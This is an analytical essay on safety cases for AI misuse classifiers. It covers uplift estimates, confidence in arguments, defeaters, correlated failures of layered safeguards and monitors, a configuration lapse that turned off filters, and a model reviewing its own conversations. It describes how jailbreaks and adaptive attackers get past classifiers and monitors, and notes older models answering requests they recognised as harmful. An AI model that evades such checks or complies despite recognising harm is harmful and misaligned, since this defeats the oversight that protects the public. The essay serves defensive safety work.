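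Small trials add little to this. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) described a study in which 20 novices planned how to reconstruct a dangerous virus with help from either Reflection's AI model, Beam, or a competitor, Kimi K3. The difference between the two groups was not statistically significant, and one participant's unusual result could shift the averages. Reflection nonetheless concluded that neither model offers material uplift to novices, but 20 people are too few to support that conclusion. Even if all ten people in a group failed, the true success rate could be as high as 26%, by the same reasoning as the rule of three.

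### What experts have to guess

Where there are no trials, the safety case relies on expert judgement, and the laboratory trial gave an unusual opportunity to check that judgement. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 77 people to predict the result beforehand. The median forecast was that 12% of participants would succeed without AI and 27% with it, but AI made no detectable difference. The 17 virologists were the least accurate, with median forecasts of 30% without AI and 40% with it, although the groups were too small to be sure of the ranking.

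A developer can't fix this by scaling expert estimates down, because experts have also underestimated AI progress. In an earlier survey, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, most participants thought AI would not match a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025.

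The number of attempts, $a$, and the damage per success, $D$, are even harder to estimate. Anthropic observed in a risk report from February 2026 that terrorist attacks with chemical or biological weapons have been rare and have caused limited casualties, so there is little history from which to estimate $a$. There is no record of a novice causing a pandemic from which to estimate $D$. Even the cost of a pandemic that has already happened is disputed. Anthropic's sources include a United Nations forecast that COVID-19 would cost the world economy nearly \$8.5 trillion in output over two years, and an estimate of \$16 trillion in total harm to the United States alone.

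Some researchers survey people about the overall risk rather than the individual inputs. Parry and colleagues' respondents gave a median chance of 0.3% that humans would accidentally or deliberately cause an outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or \$1 trillion in damage. A quarter of them said 0.005% or less and another quarter said 1% or more, a 200-fold difference. When asked to imagine that a repeat of the trial found a fivefold uplift in laboratory success, they raised their median forecast only to 0.7%, so they evidently thought that much besides a lack of laboratory skill keeps novices from causing an outbreak.

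Experts in the earlier survey expected safeguards to help. The median expert put the yearly risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus, and at 0.4% if there were also compulsory screening of synthetic DNA orders and protections against jailbreaks. By these estimates, the two safeguards together would remove almost nine tenths of the increase over the 0.3% baseline. Because the survey combined them, a developer cannot tell how much of that reduction to credit to its classifier.

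Perhaps the biggest gap is $w(t)$. The example shows that the benefit of safeguards depends almost entirely on how long attackers persist, and no trial measures this. In the laboratory trial, 128 of the 153 participants attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions. But they were paid by the hour and had no violent aim, so would-be mass murderers may be far more or far less persistent.

### Is an uncertain model better than none?

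Clymer and colleagues argue that even a model as rough as theirs is generally more helpful than no model, but they advise caution whenever the safety case is sensitive to the model's details. Their argument is convincing for some uses of the model and weak for others.

The argument is strongest when the uncertain inputs cancel out. If $a$ and $D$ are the same with and without safeguards, then neither affects $R_{\text{post}}/R_{\text{pre}}$, the share of the unguarded model's risk that remains once safeguards are in place. In the example, the safeguards leave a tenth of the risk whether there are ten attempts a year or a thousand. A developer can compare two classifiers, or judge how much worse a new jailbreak makes things, without estimating $a$ or $D$. The ratio still depends on how long attackers persist, however, and the developer still needs $a$ and $D$ to support the safety case's top-level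 claim, which is about the absolute amount of harm.

A rough model can also support a conclusion that holds across the plausible range of its inputs. Anterola and colleagues estimate that public access to the most capable models could add about \$68 billion a year in harm from cyberattacks. They scale this from a figure for global cybercrime that could be five times too high or half the true value. Even a fifth of \$68 billion is far above their \$1 billion reference level, so uncertainty about the cybercrime figure doesn't change the conclusion, though it still depends on their other assumptions.

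Anterola and colleagues' conclusion about restricting access to vetted users is much less secure. To get below \$1 billion, restrictions and safeguards would have to cut exposure to about 1.5% of its level under public access. They present this as a target for auditors to check, because their own figures for how much each kind of restriction helps are unsourced guesses. For biology, they think the evidence is too thin to set any numerical threshold. A safety case for a classifier resembles the vetted-access question more than the public-access one, because its conclusion usually depends on exactly how much the safeguards reduce the risk.

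Choosing a cautious value for every input can make a reasonably safe model look unacceptable, because the errors multiply. If a developer sets $a$, $D$ and the chance of success each five times too high, the estimate comes out 125 times too high. Clymer and colleagues worry about "crying wolf" in this way. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) recommends asking experts for a range for each input and combining the ranges by Monte Carlo simulation, which repeatedly draws a random value from each range and records the results. If each of the three inputs could be up to five times too high or too low, and the errors are independent, the combined estimate would usually be within a factor of about 16 of the truth. But experts' errors are often not independent. Most people who forecast the laboratory trial were wrong in the same direction, so the true range may be wider than the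 simulation suggests.

The developer might also adjust the guesses until the answer falls below the threshold. Suppose the threshold in the example were 0.05 extra successes a year. The case would then pass if evasion adds 71 days and fail if it adds 69. A developer who has already seen the red-team results could pass by assuming that attackers are slightly less patient, and nobody could prove the assumption wrong. Fixing the expert inputs before the red team starts would make this harder. Publishing the values at which the conclusion changes would also help, because critics would know which assumptions to challenge.

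A risk assessment that leaves out the numbers still relies on guesses. Anthropic's risk report rated the danger of novices making known chemical or biological weapons as "very low but not negligible". Reaching that judgement requires some view of how many people will try, how long they will persist and how much the safeguards will slow them down. An explicit model at least lets a critic who thinks attackers are more patient enter a different number and see whether the case still holds.

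## How much confidence does the whole argument deserve?

The uplift model estimates the risk, but a flaw in the argument behind that estimate could make it wrong. Two developers could both estimate 0.018 extra successful attacks a year, one from careful tests and the other from a string of guesses. Whoever decides whether to release the AI model needs to know both the estimated risk and how far to trust the argument for it.

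*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) compares confidence in a safety case to confidence in a weather forecast. If a forecaster predicts sun, and such predictions have been right 19 times out of 20, listeners can be 95% confident in the forecast. The 95% describes the forecaster's record rather than the weather. The claim in a safety case can itself be a probability, so a developer might be 95% confident that the yearly chance of a disaster is below one in ten million.

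Bloomfield (2024) combines the two. If $c$ is the confidence that the argument is right, then

$$\text{expected risk} = c \times \text{claimed risk} + (1-c) \times \text{worst-case risk if the argument is wrong}.$$

In the invented example with ten attempts a year, the safeguards cut the uplift to 0.018 successes a year, compared with 0.198 if evading them took no effort. A developer who is 90% confident in the lower figure, and assumes the higher one otherwise, should expect an uplift of $0.9 \times 0.018 + 0.1 \times 0.198 = 0.036$ successes a year, twice the original estimate.

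Doubt about the argument matters even more when the claimed risk is tiny. Suppose a developer claims a yearly risk of one in ten million, but the risk would be one in a thousand if the argument were wrong. With 95% confidence in the argument, the expected risk is about one in 20,000, or 500 times the claimed figure. Lowering the claim to one in a hundred million would hardly change the expected risk. To keep the expected risk below twice the original claim, the developer would need about 99.99% confidence in the argument.

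A developer who can't reach that level can make a weaker claim with more confidence. In *Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2020) give the example of 90% confidence that a system meets a demanding safety level and 99% confidence that it meets the level below. They would cover the remaining 1% with a conservative assumption about what happens if the argument is wrong.

### How Assurance 2.0 works

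Assurance 2.0 is Bloomfield and Rushby's method for building safety cases and judging how much confidence they deserve. It uses the usual tree of claims supported by evidence, and it requires a written justification for each step from subclaims to their parent claim.

Many steps also need a side-claim, a condition that must hold for the subclaims to establish the parent. For example, when a developer splits a risk into several routes, the side-claim is that no important route is missing. Bloomfield and Rushby want every step to be deductive, so that the parent must be true if the subclaims and the side-claim are. A step that only makes the parent likely has a gap, and they want the developer to write it down so that critics can challenge it.

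Evidence needs both a measured claim, about what the developer measured, and a useful claim, about what the measurement means. For example, the measured claim might be "our red team took 30 hours to find a jailbreak" and the useful claim "a novice would need at least 30 hours". *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) uses an example from the Second World War to show the danger of confusing the two. The US Army Air Force examined planes returning from combat to decide where to add armour, and found 1.73 bullet holes per square foot in the fuselage but 1.11 in the engines. The statistician Abraham Wald pointed out that planes with badly damaged engines had not come back, so the engines needed the armour. A developer who studies only the jailbreaks its monitoring has caught could make the same mistake.

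The developer also has to ask whether the evidence would look different if the claim were false. One way to measure this, which also came out of Good and Turing's codebreaking, compares how likely the evidence $E$ is if the claim $C$ is true and if it is false:

$$\log\frac{P(E \mid C)}{P(E \mid \text{not } C)}.$$

Suppose red-teamers spend 3,000 hours attacking a classifier and find no universal jailbreak. That result is certain if none exists. If universal jailbreaks do exist and red-teamers find them at the same rate as people did in Anthropic's public challenge, there is still a 44% chance of finding none. The result is therefore only a little over twice as likely if there is no universal jailbreak. Someone who thought the two possibilities equally likely before the test should now be about 69% confident that there is none.

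Repeating the same kind of test adds less and less confidence, because after one clean result, another is not very surprising even if the claim is false. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore advise developers to look for a different kind of evidence. For a classifier, this might mean hiring a second team that uses unfamiliar methods of attack rather than paying the first team for another month.

All of this belongs to the positive perspective, in which the developer builds the argument and checks that it is sound. In the negative perspective, people look for defeaters, which are reasons to doubt a claim, a piece of evidence or a step of reasoning. Barrett and colleagues distinguish three types:

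- A rebutting defeater is evidence that the claim is false, such as a novice who got past the classifier in an afternoon.
- An undermining defeater is a weakness in the evidence, such as a grader that missed many successful attacks.
- An undercutting defeater leaves the evidence intact but breaks its link to the claim. The 30 hours may be accurate, for example, but the red team may have attacked an older version.

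Until somebody answers a defeater, the claim it attacks counts as unsupported, and so does every claim that depends on it, up to the top of the tree. An unsupported claim may still be true. For example, if a grader missed successes, the classifier may still be strong, but the developer can no longer use those results to show it.

The residual perspective deals with doubts that nobody can remove. The developer has to assess the risk each one poses and either accept that risk or change the system. Bloomfield and Rushby call a case "indefeasible" when everyone involved is confident that no remaining credible doubt would change the decision. An indefeasible case can still contain doubts, as long as people have examined them and found them too minor to change the decision.

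### Doubts that nobody can remove

Barrett and colleagues take three kinds of residual doubt from Assurance 2.0 and add a fourth, contextual doubt:

- Deductiveness doubt is about whether a step really follows. The developer may have overlooked a route to harm.
- Evidential doubt is about small weaknesses in the evidence, especially one that affects many items at once, such as a grading error common to every red-team test.
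- Interior doubt is about a step that is logically valid but unsound in its setting. An argument that assumes attackers work alone may fail for a service whose users trade jailbreaks.
- Contextual doubt is about outside events that the developer cannot control. Another company might release an assistant that makes novices much better at writing jailbreaks.

Contextual doubt matters particularly for classifiers because the safety case can become false even if the classifier, the model and the developer's procedures stay the same. Barrett and colleagues describe their addition as preliminary. A separate category at least prompts somebody to check the developer's assumptions about the outside world, though one could argue that those assumptions already belong in the argument as claims.

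In *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (2025), Bloomfield and Rushby also grade residual doubts by the risk they pose. A significant doubt is too serious to accept, and the developer has to address it as a defeater. A minor doubt is acceptable alone, but many together might not be. Minor doubts are manageable if their number and combined severity stay below the threshold of concern. Negligible doubts stay below it even when there are many.

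This grading works only if somebody can estimate the likelihood and consequences of being wrong. Barrett and colleagues had difficulty applying it to the cyber safety case by Goemans and colleagues, which relies on monitoring to catch new kinds of attack after release. Monitoring may miss some of them, and to grade that doubt, the developer would have to assess the danger of attacks that nobody has yet imagined. The safety case relies on monitoring in order to avoid that assessment. Barrett and colleagues suggest putting more emphasis on resilience, so that the system can cope with surprises.

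### Counting the defeaters

Some safety engineers build the whole argument out of defeaters, which are reasons why the claim "the system is safe" might be false. The developer lists these reasons and tries to eliminate each one. This method, called eliminative argumentation, applies Francis Bacon's 1620 proposal that scientists could establish a theory by refuting the reasons it might be false.

Its inventors also proposed a score, $x|y$, where $y$ is the number of defeaters in the argument and $x$ is the number resolved. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (Diemert, Shortt and Weber, 2024) describes this score. A case with 18 of 20 defeaters resolved scores 18|20, read as "18 out of 20". This doesn't mean the claim has a 90% probability of being true, since one of the two open defeaters might be fatal and the other trivial.

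Looking for defeaters can be very useful. Diemert and colleagues interviewed 19 people who work on safety cases, and 12 had used defeaters. One of the 12 had already produced a safety case for each release of a product. When their organisation first looked for defeaters, it found about 25 previously unknown problems, roughly 12 of which were hard to fix.

The score itself is much less useful, because $y$ counts only the defeaters that somebody thought of. A team that searches for an afternoon and resolves all five defeaters it finds will score 5|5. A team that searches for months might score 57|60 and have a far stronger case. The organisation with 25 unseen problems could also have had a full score before its search. The practitioners also noted that there is no clear point at which to stop looking. They added that an author can often reword an ordinary claim as a defeater, so a developer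 could raise both numbers without learning anything.

Safety engineers disagree about whether resolving a defeater should increase confidence or only restore the confidence people had before anyone raised the doubt. Those who favor an increase give credit for the work of finding and answering the doubt. That credit should probably depend on how likely the search was to find a fatal flaw. Finding none is good evidence if capable critics with full access would very likely have found one, but not if the critics had only a week and a summary of the safeguards.

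For a classifier, the defeaters missing from $y$ are unlikely to be a random or harmless selection. Attackers look for weaknesses that the developer hasn't thought of, so the most important defeater may be one that is missing.

### How small doubts add up

A safety case needs all of its essential claims to be true, so doubts accumulate even when every claim looks strong. Suppose an argument has five necessary claims and the developer is 95% confident in each. If the claims are independent, the confidence that all five are true is

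$$0.95^5 \approx 77\%.$$

The chance that at least one claim is false can't exceed the sum of the doubts about each claim, even if the claims aren't independent. With five claims and 5% doubt about each, that sum is 25%, so confidence that all five are true is at least 75%. It could be as high as 95% if the claims were either all true or all false.

Real arguments have more claims than this. The tree in Clymer and colleagues' worked example has 11 claims at the ends of its branches. If a developer were 95% confident in each, its confidence that all 11 are true would be about 57% if the claims were independent, and at least 45% however they were related. To be 95% confident in the whole tree, the developer would need about 99.5% confidence in each claim. That much confidence is hard to justify for a judgement about how long would-be attackers persist.

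Barrett and colleagues tried this kind of calculation on a small part of a cyber safety case. The parent claim was that the developer would take its AI system offline within seven days of a new kind of attack. This depended on detecting the attack within a day, revising the safety case within five days and shutting the system down within one more day. Including side-claims, the fragment had seven components, which they gave illustrative confidences, such as 60% for the evidence on detection and 90% for the evidence on revision. Multiplying these confidences gave about 22% for the parent claim. The doubts added up to more than 100%, so the cautious method gave a lower bound of zero. Reaching 95% would have required 99.3% confidence in every component.

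The inputs are the weak point. To make them more repeatable, Barrett and colleagues had 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, play experts in various fields and revise their estimates over up to five rounds. On 100 forecasting questions, this panel was better calibrated than the human forecasts on the website Metaculus. They then asked the panel about eight defeaters to the cyber case, and it gave seven of them a 62% to 73% chance of being right. The estimates changed little when they repeated the exercise, so the method is consistent, but the estimates could still be wrong because all 50 experts were the same model and could easily share the same mistake.

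Multiplying confidences also has odd side effects. A developer can raise the result by deleting a claim, and a thorough case with many small steps scores worse than a sloppy one with a few big leaps. Bloomfield and Rushby no longer recommend simple multiplication or adding up doubts for general use. In their 2025 report, they choose the calculation according to how the subclaims support the parent:

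- If each subclaim depends on the ones before it, the developer multiplies the confidence in each one given that the earlier ones are true. This applies to the shutdown example, where the answer is still 22%.
- If the subclaims cover separate situations, the developer takes an average of the confidences, weighted by how much of the concern each situation accounts for.
- If the subclaims are independent lines of support for the same conclusion, the developer multiplies the doubts, so extra support raises confidence.

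The last calculation can greatly reduce doubt. If one line of evidence leaves a 5% doubt and an independent one leaves 10%, together they leave only 0.5%. But independence is itself a side-claim. If the developer is only 90% confident in it, the formula lowers overall confidence to about 89.5%, which is less than the 95% from the stronger line alone. More supporting evidence should not make an assessor less confident, so in such a case it is better to keep the 95% and give the second line no credit.

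According to Barrett and colleagues' summary of the 19 interviews, 13 practitioners had negative opinions of quantitative methods, one had a positive opinion and five had no clear view. Graydon and Holloway had earlier examined 12 ways of calculating confidence and found that every one could produce implausible results. Bloomfield and Rushby think this happened because the methods were meant to check an argument's logic and measure confidence in it at the same time. They calculate confidence only for arguments that people have already judged sound, and they said the absolute values from their earlier calculations have little significance.

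The numbers are more useful for deciding what to work on. Suppose a developer is 99% confident in each of ten independent claims and 80% confident in an eleventh, which gives about 72% overall. Making the ten strong claims certain would raise the total only to 80%, while raising the weak one to 95% would bring it to 86%. This comparison holds even if all the inputs are somewhat wrong.

### Testing one claim: the red team beats the attackers

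Much of the case for a classifier, including any statistical estimate of residual risk, depends on the claim that the red team is more capable than the attackers. The table lists ten reasons to doubt this claim. A doubt is closed if the developer can show it is unfounded or change the test so that it no longer applies. It is bounded if the developer can limit how much difference it makes, and accepted if neither is possible.

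| Reason to doubt the claim | What the developer can do | Status |
|---|---|---|
| The red team had less time or money than an attacker | Match the attacker's resources and keep records | Closed |
| Red-teamers gain if the model passes | Hire people with no stake in the release | Closed |
| "Capable" means skill at jailbreaking in one part of the case and knowledge of biology in another | Define the word and test both skills | Closed |
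| The developer thinks attackers are weak because its logs show few successes | Drop this evidence, since the logs omit successes that nobody noticed | Closed |
| Red-teamers keep their best jailbreaks to sell | Pay competitive rewards and watch the market | Bounded |
| The best of many attackers beats the average red-teamer | Use the fastest red-teamer's time and allow for the number of attackers | Bounded |
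| Red-teamers all think alike | Have a separately recruited team attack and compare what each finds | Bounded |
| New AI tools make attackers more capable | Retest with the new tools and keep the case short-lived | Bounded |
| Real attackers differ from the novices used for comparison | Nothing conclusive, because real attackers won't volunteer | Accepted |
| Somebody has a private technique that no red-teamer knows | Nothing before it appears | Accepted |

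The score is 4|10 if only closed doubts count as resolved and 8|10 if bounded doubts also count. The last row is probably the most dangerous, but neither score reflects this.

To see whether the developer can accept that doubt, suppose there is a 5% chance this year that somebody has a private technique that makes evasion effortless. Such a technique would raise the uplift in the invented example from 0.018 to 0.198, so the doubt adds $0.05 \times 0.18 = 0.009$ to the expected uplift, for a total of 0.027. The developer could accept the doubt if the threshold were 0.05, but if it were 0.02, the doubt would be significant in Bloomfield and Rushby's terms, and the developer would need another safeguard or a narrower release.

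Somebody also has to be responsible for accepting the doubt. Feakins and colleagues explain that in safety engineering a "risk owner" decides whether to accept a residual risk or spend more on reducing it, and the developer documents what it has done about the risk. If the last two rows of the table have no named risk owner, the developer has probably overlooked them rather than accepted them.

### Criticism from safety engineers

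Feakins and colleagues think AI researchers have adopted the term "safety case" without enough of the practice behind it. AI researchers justify safety cases partly by pointing to their long use in other industries. That record is relevant only if AI safety cases use the methods that made those in other industries work.

Their main complaint is that safety cases for frontier AI concentrate on the moment of release. An aircraft engine is safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout its development, and testing it by firing birds into it is only one part of the argument for its safety. An AI developer who tests a finished model and reports that nothing went wrong has skipped most of that work. In a safety case about misuse, the missing part would include decisions about what dangerous material to leave out of the training data, made long before anyone built a classifier.

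They also object to how researchers write the arguments. The cyber case by Goemans and colleagues, they say, attaches evidence directly to the claim that the system poses no risk of novel attacks, without explaining why that evidence is enough. They criticise an influential framework for recommending "risk cases", which argue that a system is dangerous, alongside safety cases. The British defence ministry had already reviewed and rejected that method, and the method's inventors meant it to replace safety cases rather than accompany them.

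The complaint about timing is only partly fair to Clymer and colleagues' worked example, which keeps a red team working after release and requires the developer to respond when the estimated risk rises. But the example starts from a finished model, so the complaint still holds for earlier decisions. Feakins and colleagues' own sketch starts with training data and moves through refusal training to further guardrails, after which the owner accepts the remaining risk. However, it doesn't estimate how large that risk is, and Feakins and colleagues concede that many quantitative methods from safety engineering will be hard to apply to systems this uncertain.

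### Does a safety case invite confirmation bias?

An older objection applies to safety cases in every industry. The safety engineer Nancy Leveson has argued that people who set out to show that a system is safe tend to notice evidence for that conclusion and overlook evidence against it. She would rather have engineers try to show that the system is unsafe.

The usual example is the Nimrod, a British military aircraft. In 2006 one caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. The Nimrod had a safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave's official 2009 review found that it had missed the danger. The review also found that the people who prepared the case had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for so long. An AI developer could easily reason the same way about a classifier that has protected several models without a known disaster.

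Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby (2024), who support Assurance 2.0, accept in *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation in Assurance 2.0* that human judgement is fallible and prone to confirmation bias. They respond by making the search for defeaters part of the case. Bloomfield and Rushby also suggest asking a separate team to write a countercase, which argues that the top claim is false. That team has the easier job because one strong defeater is enough.

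Barrett and colleagues compare this to a trial, where the defence and the prosecution are both biased but their biases largely cancel out. They recommend challenges from within the team, then from elsewhere in the company and finally from outsiders. As evidence that outsiders help, they cite a review of a missile defence system that uncovered a risk of accidental launch. A person involved thought the reviewers found the risk partly because they were not trying to confirm that the system was safe.

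This is a good reply to Leveson's objection, but only if the challengers can win. A defendant doesn't employ the prosecutor, but a developer may choose its reviewers, pay them and decide what they see. Biases also cancel only where the two sides disagree, so if everyone assumes that attackers need many answers from the model, no one will challenge that assumption. All 19 people in Diemert and colleagues' study had used some form of review to gain confidence in a case, but one of them worried that people rely on it too much. The evidence that defeaters help also comes from stories like these, and people are less likely to repeat stories about searches that found nothing useful.

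Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, makes a related criticism, which Feakins and colleagues discuss. He thinks safety cases harm people's reasoning and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence instead. But developers still have to decide what the evidence implies about releasing the model. If they don't write that reasoning down, it is just as open to bias and harder for anyone else to check.

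### Leaving a place for unknown doubts

A safety case for a classifier can't be fully indefeasible by Bloomfield and Rushby's standard. They wrote in 2020 that a case isn't indefeasible if there may be doubts that nobody knows about, and there may always be some when the set of attacks is open-ended. Rushby (2020) accepts in *The Indefeasibility Criterion for Assurance Cases* that full knowledge would require omniscience and that people can hope only for well-justified belief. The developer can still make clear in the safety case that unknown doubts may remain.

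Assurance 2.0 offers several ways to do this. An author who can't make a step deductive can add a side-claim labelled "something missing here" and leave it without evidence, so that the gap stays in the diagram. In one example, Bloomfield and Rushby added a claim called "other doubts" because they were unsure that they had found every source of doubt. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), in their templates for autonomous systems that use machine learning, include "the case is incomplete" among their examples of doubts to consider. In the 2025 report, a residual doubt can stand for a missing or unknown part of the argument, and the developer can attach a probability to it.

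For a classifier, the developer could add the claim "no defeater outside this list would change the conclusion". If the developer is 90% confident in this claim, adding it to the five independent claims at 95% lowers overall confidence from 77% to about 70%. Leaving it out is equivalent to assigning it 100% confidence.

The 90% should be based on some evidence. One source is the record of earlier reviews. If every new reviewer finds something serious, the case is probably still missing something. Another source is a method ecologists use to count animals. Suppose two teams review the case separately, one finding 20 defeaters and the other 15, with 10 in common. Together they have found 25. If the teams searched independently and every defeater was equally easy to find, the estimated total is $20 \times 15 / 10 = 30$, so about five are missing. Teams with similar training will overlook the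 same things, so the true number is probably higher.

The developer can then write a useful entry stating, for example, that reviewers found 25 defeaters and probably missed at least five, that the case covers only novices and only the next month, and that a named executive has accepted the remaining doubt. The entry should also name an observation that would reopen the case, such as a novice getting past the classifier faster than the quickest red-teamer did.

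## What protects people after the classifier has failed?

A developer that expects its classifier to miss some harmful requests can still argue that most of those misses will not lead to harm. Another safeguard may stop the same attacker, or the developer may notice the gap and close it before anyone finishes an attack. Developers who make the first argument tend to overestimate how independent their safeguards are, and those who make the second tend to overlook that a fast response depends on someone noticing the gap.

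The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Mitigations* (2025) sorts safeguards into five groups: limiting what the model knows, training it to refuse, detecting harmful use, controlling who gets access, and helping the rest of society defend itself. The Forum's member companies usually layer several of these. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) also describes "defense in depth", with blocking safeguards and monitoring after release.

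### When miss rates can be multiplied

Suppose two layers each miss 5% of harmful requests. Together they miss $0.05 \times 0.05 = 0.25\%$ only if the second layer also misses 5% of the requests that get past the first. It will miss more if those requests are harder for it to catch than harmful requests in general.

Now suppose that a tenth of each layer's misses have a common cause, so both layers miss those requests. These shared misses make up 0.5% of all harmful requests. Each layer's remaining misses, 4.5% of harmful requests, overlap only by chance, which adds $0.045^2 \approx 0.2\%$. The joint miss rate is therefore about 0.7%, nearly three times the first estimate. If half of each layer's misses were shared, the joint rate would be about 2.6%.

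Shared misses also limit how much further layers can help. A third independent layer would cut the joint miss rate from 0.25% to 0.0125%. But a third layer that shares the same weakness would only cut it from 0.70% to 0.51%, and no number of such layers would get it below 0.5%.

Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the general formula. If two layers miss shares $p_1$ and $p_2$ of the same requests, and $\rho$ is the correlation between their misses, then

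$$P(\text{both miss}) = p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}.$$

If two layers each miss 5% and their failures are independent, both miss 0.25% of the time. Every 0.1 of correlation between their failures adds nearly half a percentage point to that joint miss rate, about twice the rate under independence.

Some correlation is likely even if separate teams build the layers and share nothing, because some requests are harder to judge than others. Suppose two layers each miss 1% of easy harmful requests and 9% of hard ones, and half of the requests are hard. Each layer then misses 5% overall. If their errors are independent within each group, the joint miss rate is $\frac{1}{2}(0.01^2 + 0.09^2) = 0.41\%$, compared with 0.25% if their errors were independent across all requests. In general, when the layers have the same miss rates, this increase equals the variance in the miss rate across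 requests. An attacker who sends only hard requests faces a joint miss rate of 0.81%.

### What makes layers fail together

Two classifiers trained on the same examples will probably both do badly on a kind of request that the examples left out. Similarly, if a shared policy text leaves out a dangerous use, every classifier trained from it and any human reviewer who follows it may let that use through.

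Layers can also depend on the same model. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's experiment, the safeguards mostly shared no training data, but all seven operated on one target model. An attack that pushes the model out of its normal safe behaviour may also mislead a probe that reads the model's activations. How often this happens has to be measured, because difficult requests alone can also make layers fail together.

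A single setting may disable both blocking and human review, even if they appear as separate layers in a diagram. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* covers a lapse that Anthropic disclosed in August 2026. According to *AI AgentSecurity & Supply Chain* (2026), the lapse involved about 50,000 people, and the cause was a configuration setting meant for internal testing. The setting turned off the classifier's logging as well as its blocking, so human reviewers received no flagged conversations.

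Tests of the classifiers themselves would not have revealed this. If a shared switch leaves 1% of harmful requests unprotected, the two layers together miss at least 1%, even if they miss only 0.25% when they are running.

### Measuring shared failure

A developer can measure how much two layers overlap by sending the same harmful requests to both, including those the first one blocks, and counting how many get past both. Yang (2026) did this in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* for systems that check what an AI agent is about to do, such as deleting a database. One layer was a set of 174 text-matching rules, and four others were AI models acting as judges. The test included 560 actions that the layers should have blocked.

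| Pair of layers | Misses alone | Joint misses if independent | Joint misses measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules and one AI judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| Two AI judges | 10.5% each | 1.1% | 5.2% |

When one of the two judges missed a dangerous action, the other missed it about half the time. Yang converts such results into the number of independent layers that would give the same joint miss rate:

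$$n = \frac{\ln P(\text{all miss})}{\ln g},$$

where $g$ is the geometric mean of the layers' individual miss rates. The two judges are worth about 1.3 layers, and the rules with one judge about 2.1.

A layer's accuracy on its own was a poor guide to what it added to the other layers. An extra pack of rules cut the rule layer's misses from 13.9% to 11.1%, counting a referral to a human as a miss, but the extra rules caught nothing that any combination of three judges had let through. A crude list of 50 patterns missed 86% of dangerous actions by itself, yet caught a few that the judges had missed.

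The rules may be the easier layer for an attacker to defeat. Yang's test did not include an adaptive adversary, and someone who knows the rules can write an action that matches none of them. Even without an attacker, the rules missed 52.9% of dangerous actions in a collection from areas they weren't written for. A developer could therefore measure near-perfect independence between the layers on a fixed set of attacks and still have only one working layer against a real adversary.

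Alotaibi and Ahmed separate three questions that developers might confuse:

- Can an attacker get the same harmful help past each layer, using a different prompt for each?
- Does the same prompt get past both layers?
- How often does an attacker succeed against the assembled system?

The safety case needs the answer to the third question, but the multiplication argument addresses the second. Neither of the first two answers determines the third, because an attacker can search for a single prompt that gets past every layer, and some layers change the input to the next.

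In their experiment, combining separate measurements underestimated how many attacks got through the full system in every comparison precise enough to tell. It also predicted a false refusal rate of 60%, when the true rate was 83%. One probe separated ordinary harmful prompts from harmless ones well but blocked none of the optimised attacks. The strongest layer, a separate classifier, let through 3% of one kind of attack and 19% of another, even though the second kind had a thirtieth of the first's search budget.

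The main target was Vicuna-7B, a small and weakly protected open model, so these rates are weak evidence of how a current commercial system would perform. A developer can still test layers one at a time first to find out which one needs work, but should take the figure in its safety case from attacks on the whole system.

Testing the layers together takes many tests if the claimed joint miss rate is low. By the rule of three, a developer would need about 1,200 independent harmful requests with no joint miss to support a rate below 0.25%. Testing each layer separately seems to take far fewer tests, which is probably one reason people multiply the layers' individual miss rates instead.

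### A model that reviews its own conversations

In October 2026 Anthropic described a new layer of misuse detection that adds a short instruction after each of Claude's responses, asking Claude to assess the conversation (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, 2026). Claude states whether the conversation involves a potentially harmful request, what kind of harm, how urgently a human should look at it and whether Claude refused. This adds little computation because the conversation is already in the model's working memory. An article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网 puts the increase at under 2% (*每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户*, 2026).

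At a false-positive rate of 1%, self-assessment on Claude Fable 5 flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier had flagged as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones.

These percentages measure agreement with a stronger classifier. Suppose the stronger classifier catches 80% of all harmful conversations. Self-assessment then catches $0.78 \times 0.80 = 62\%$ of them if it misses everything the stronger classifier misses, and 82% if it catches all of those. The lower figure may be closer to the truth. 凤凰网 reports that Anthropic trained self-assessment on examples from a more capable model, so self-assessment may miss the same kinds of harmful conversations as that model.

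There is also evidence that the new self-assessment layer catches misuse that the earlier layers miss. Zhang, Xia and colleagues report that since June it has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods had not identified. 凤凰网 reports that in one investigation it found more than 100,000 serious violations involving child abuse from a single customer.

When Anthropic left cyberattacks or fraud out of the training examples, the model still caught nearly as many of those cases in testing as when they were included. A model that generalises across kinds of harm might therefore catch one that nobody has listed. But researchers could run this test only with categories they had already thought of, so it is weaker evidence about unlisted harms.

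O'Shei (2026), in *Claude self-assessment trades independence for context*, objects that a jailbreak that persuaded the model to help may also persuade it that the conversation was harmless. A separate classifier is at least isolated from that persuasion. This concern is serious, but a model that has been persuaded to help may still recognize that the request was harmful. According to *The bitter lesson of misuse detection*, older models often answered requests that they correctly identified as harmful, up to 30% of the time for Claude 3.7. Asking such a model afterwards whether the conversation was harmful would catch some of what it should have refused. Attackers who know about the review could try to defeat it too, so the developer should test it against jailbreaks designed both to get harmful help and to pass the review.

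Anthropic uses self-assessment for monitoring rather than blocking. 凤凰网 reports that using it to block would have reduced attackers' success rate only from 79% to 54%, because attackers can learn from each refusal what to change. They get no such feedback when they are flagged silently.

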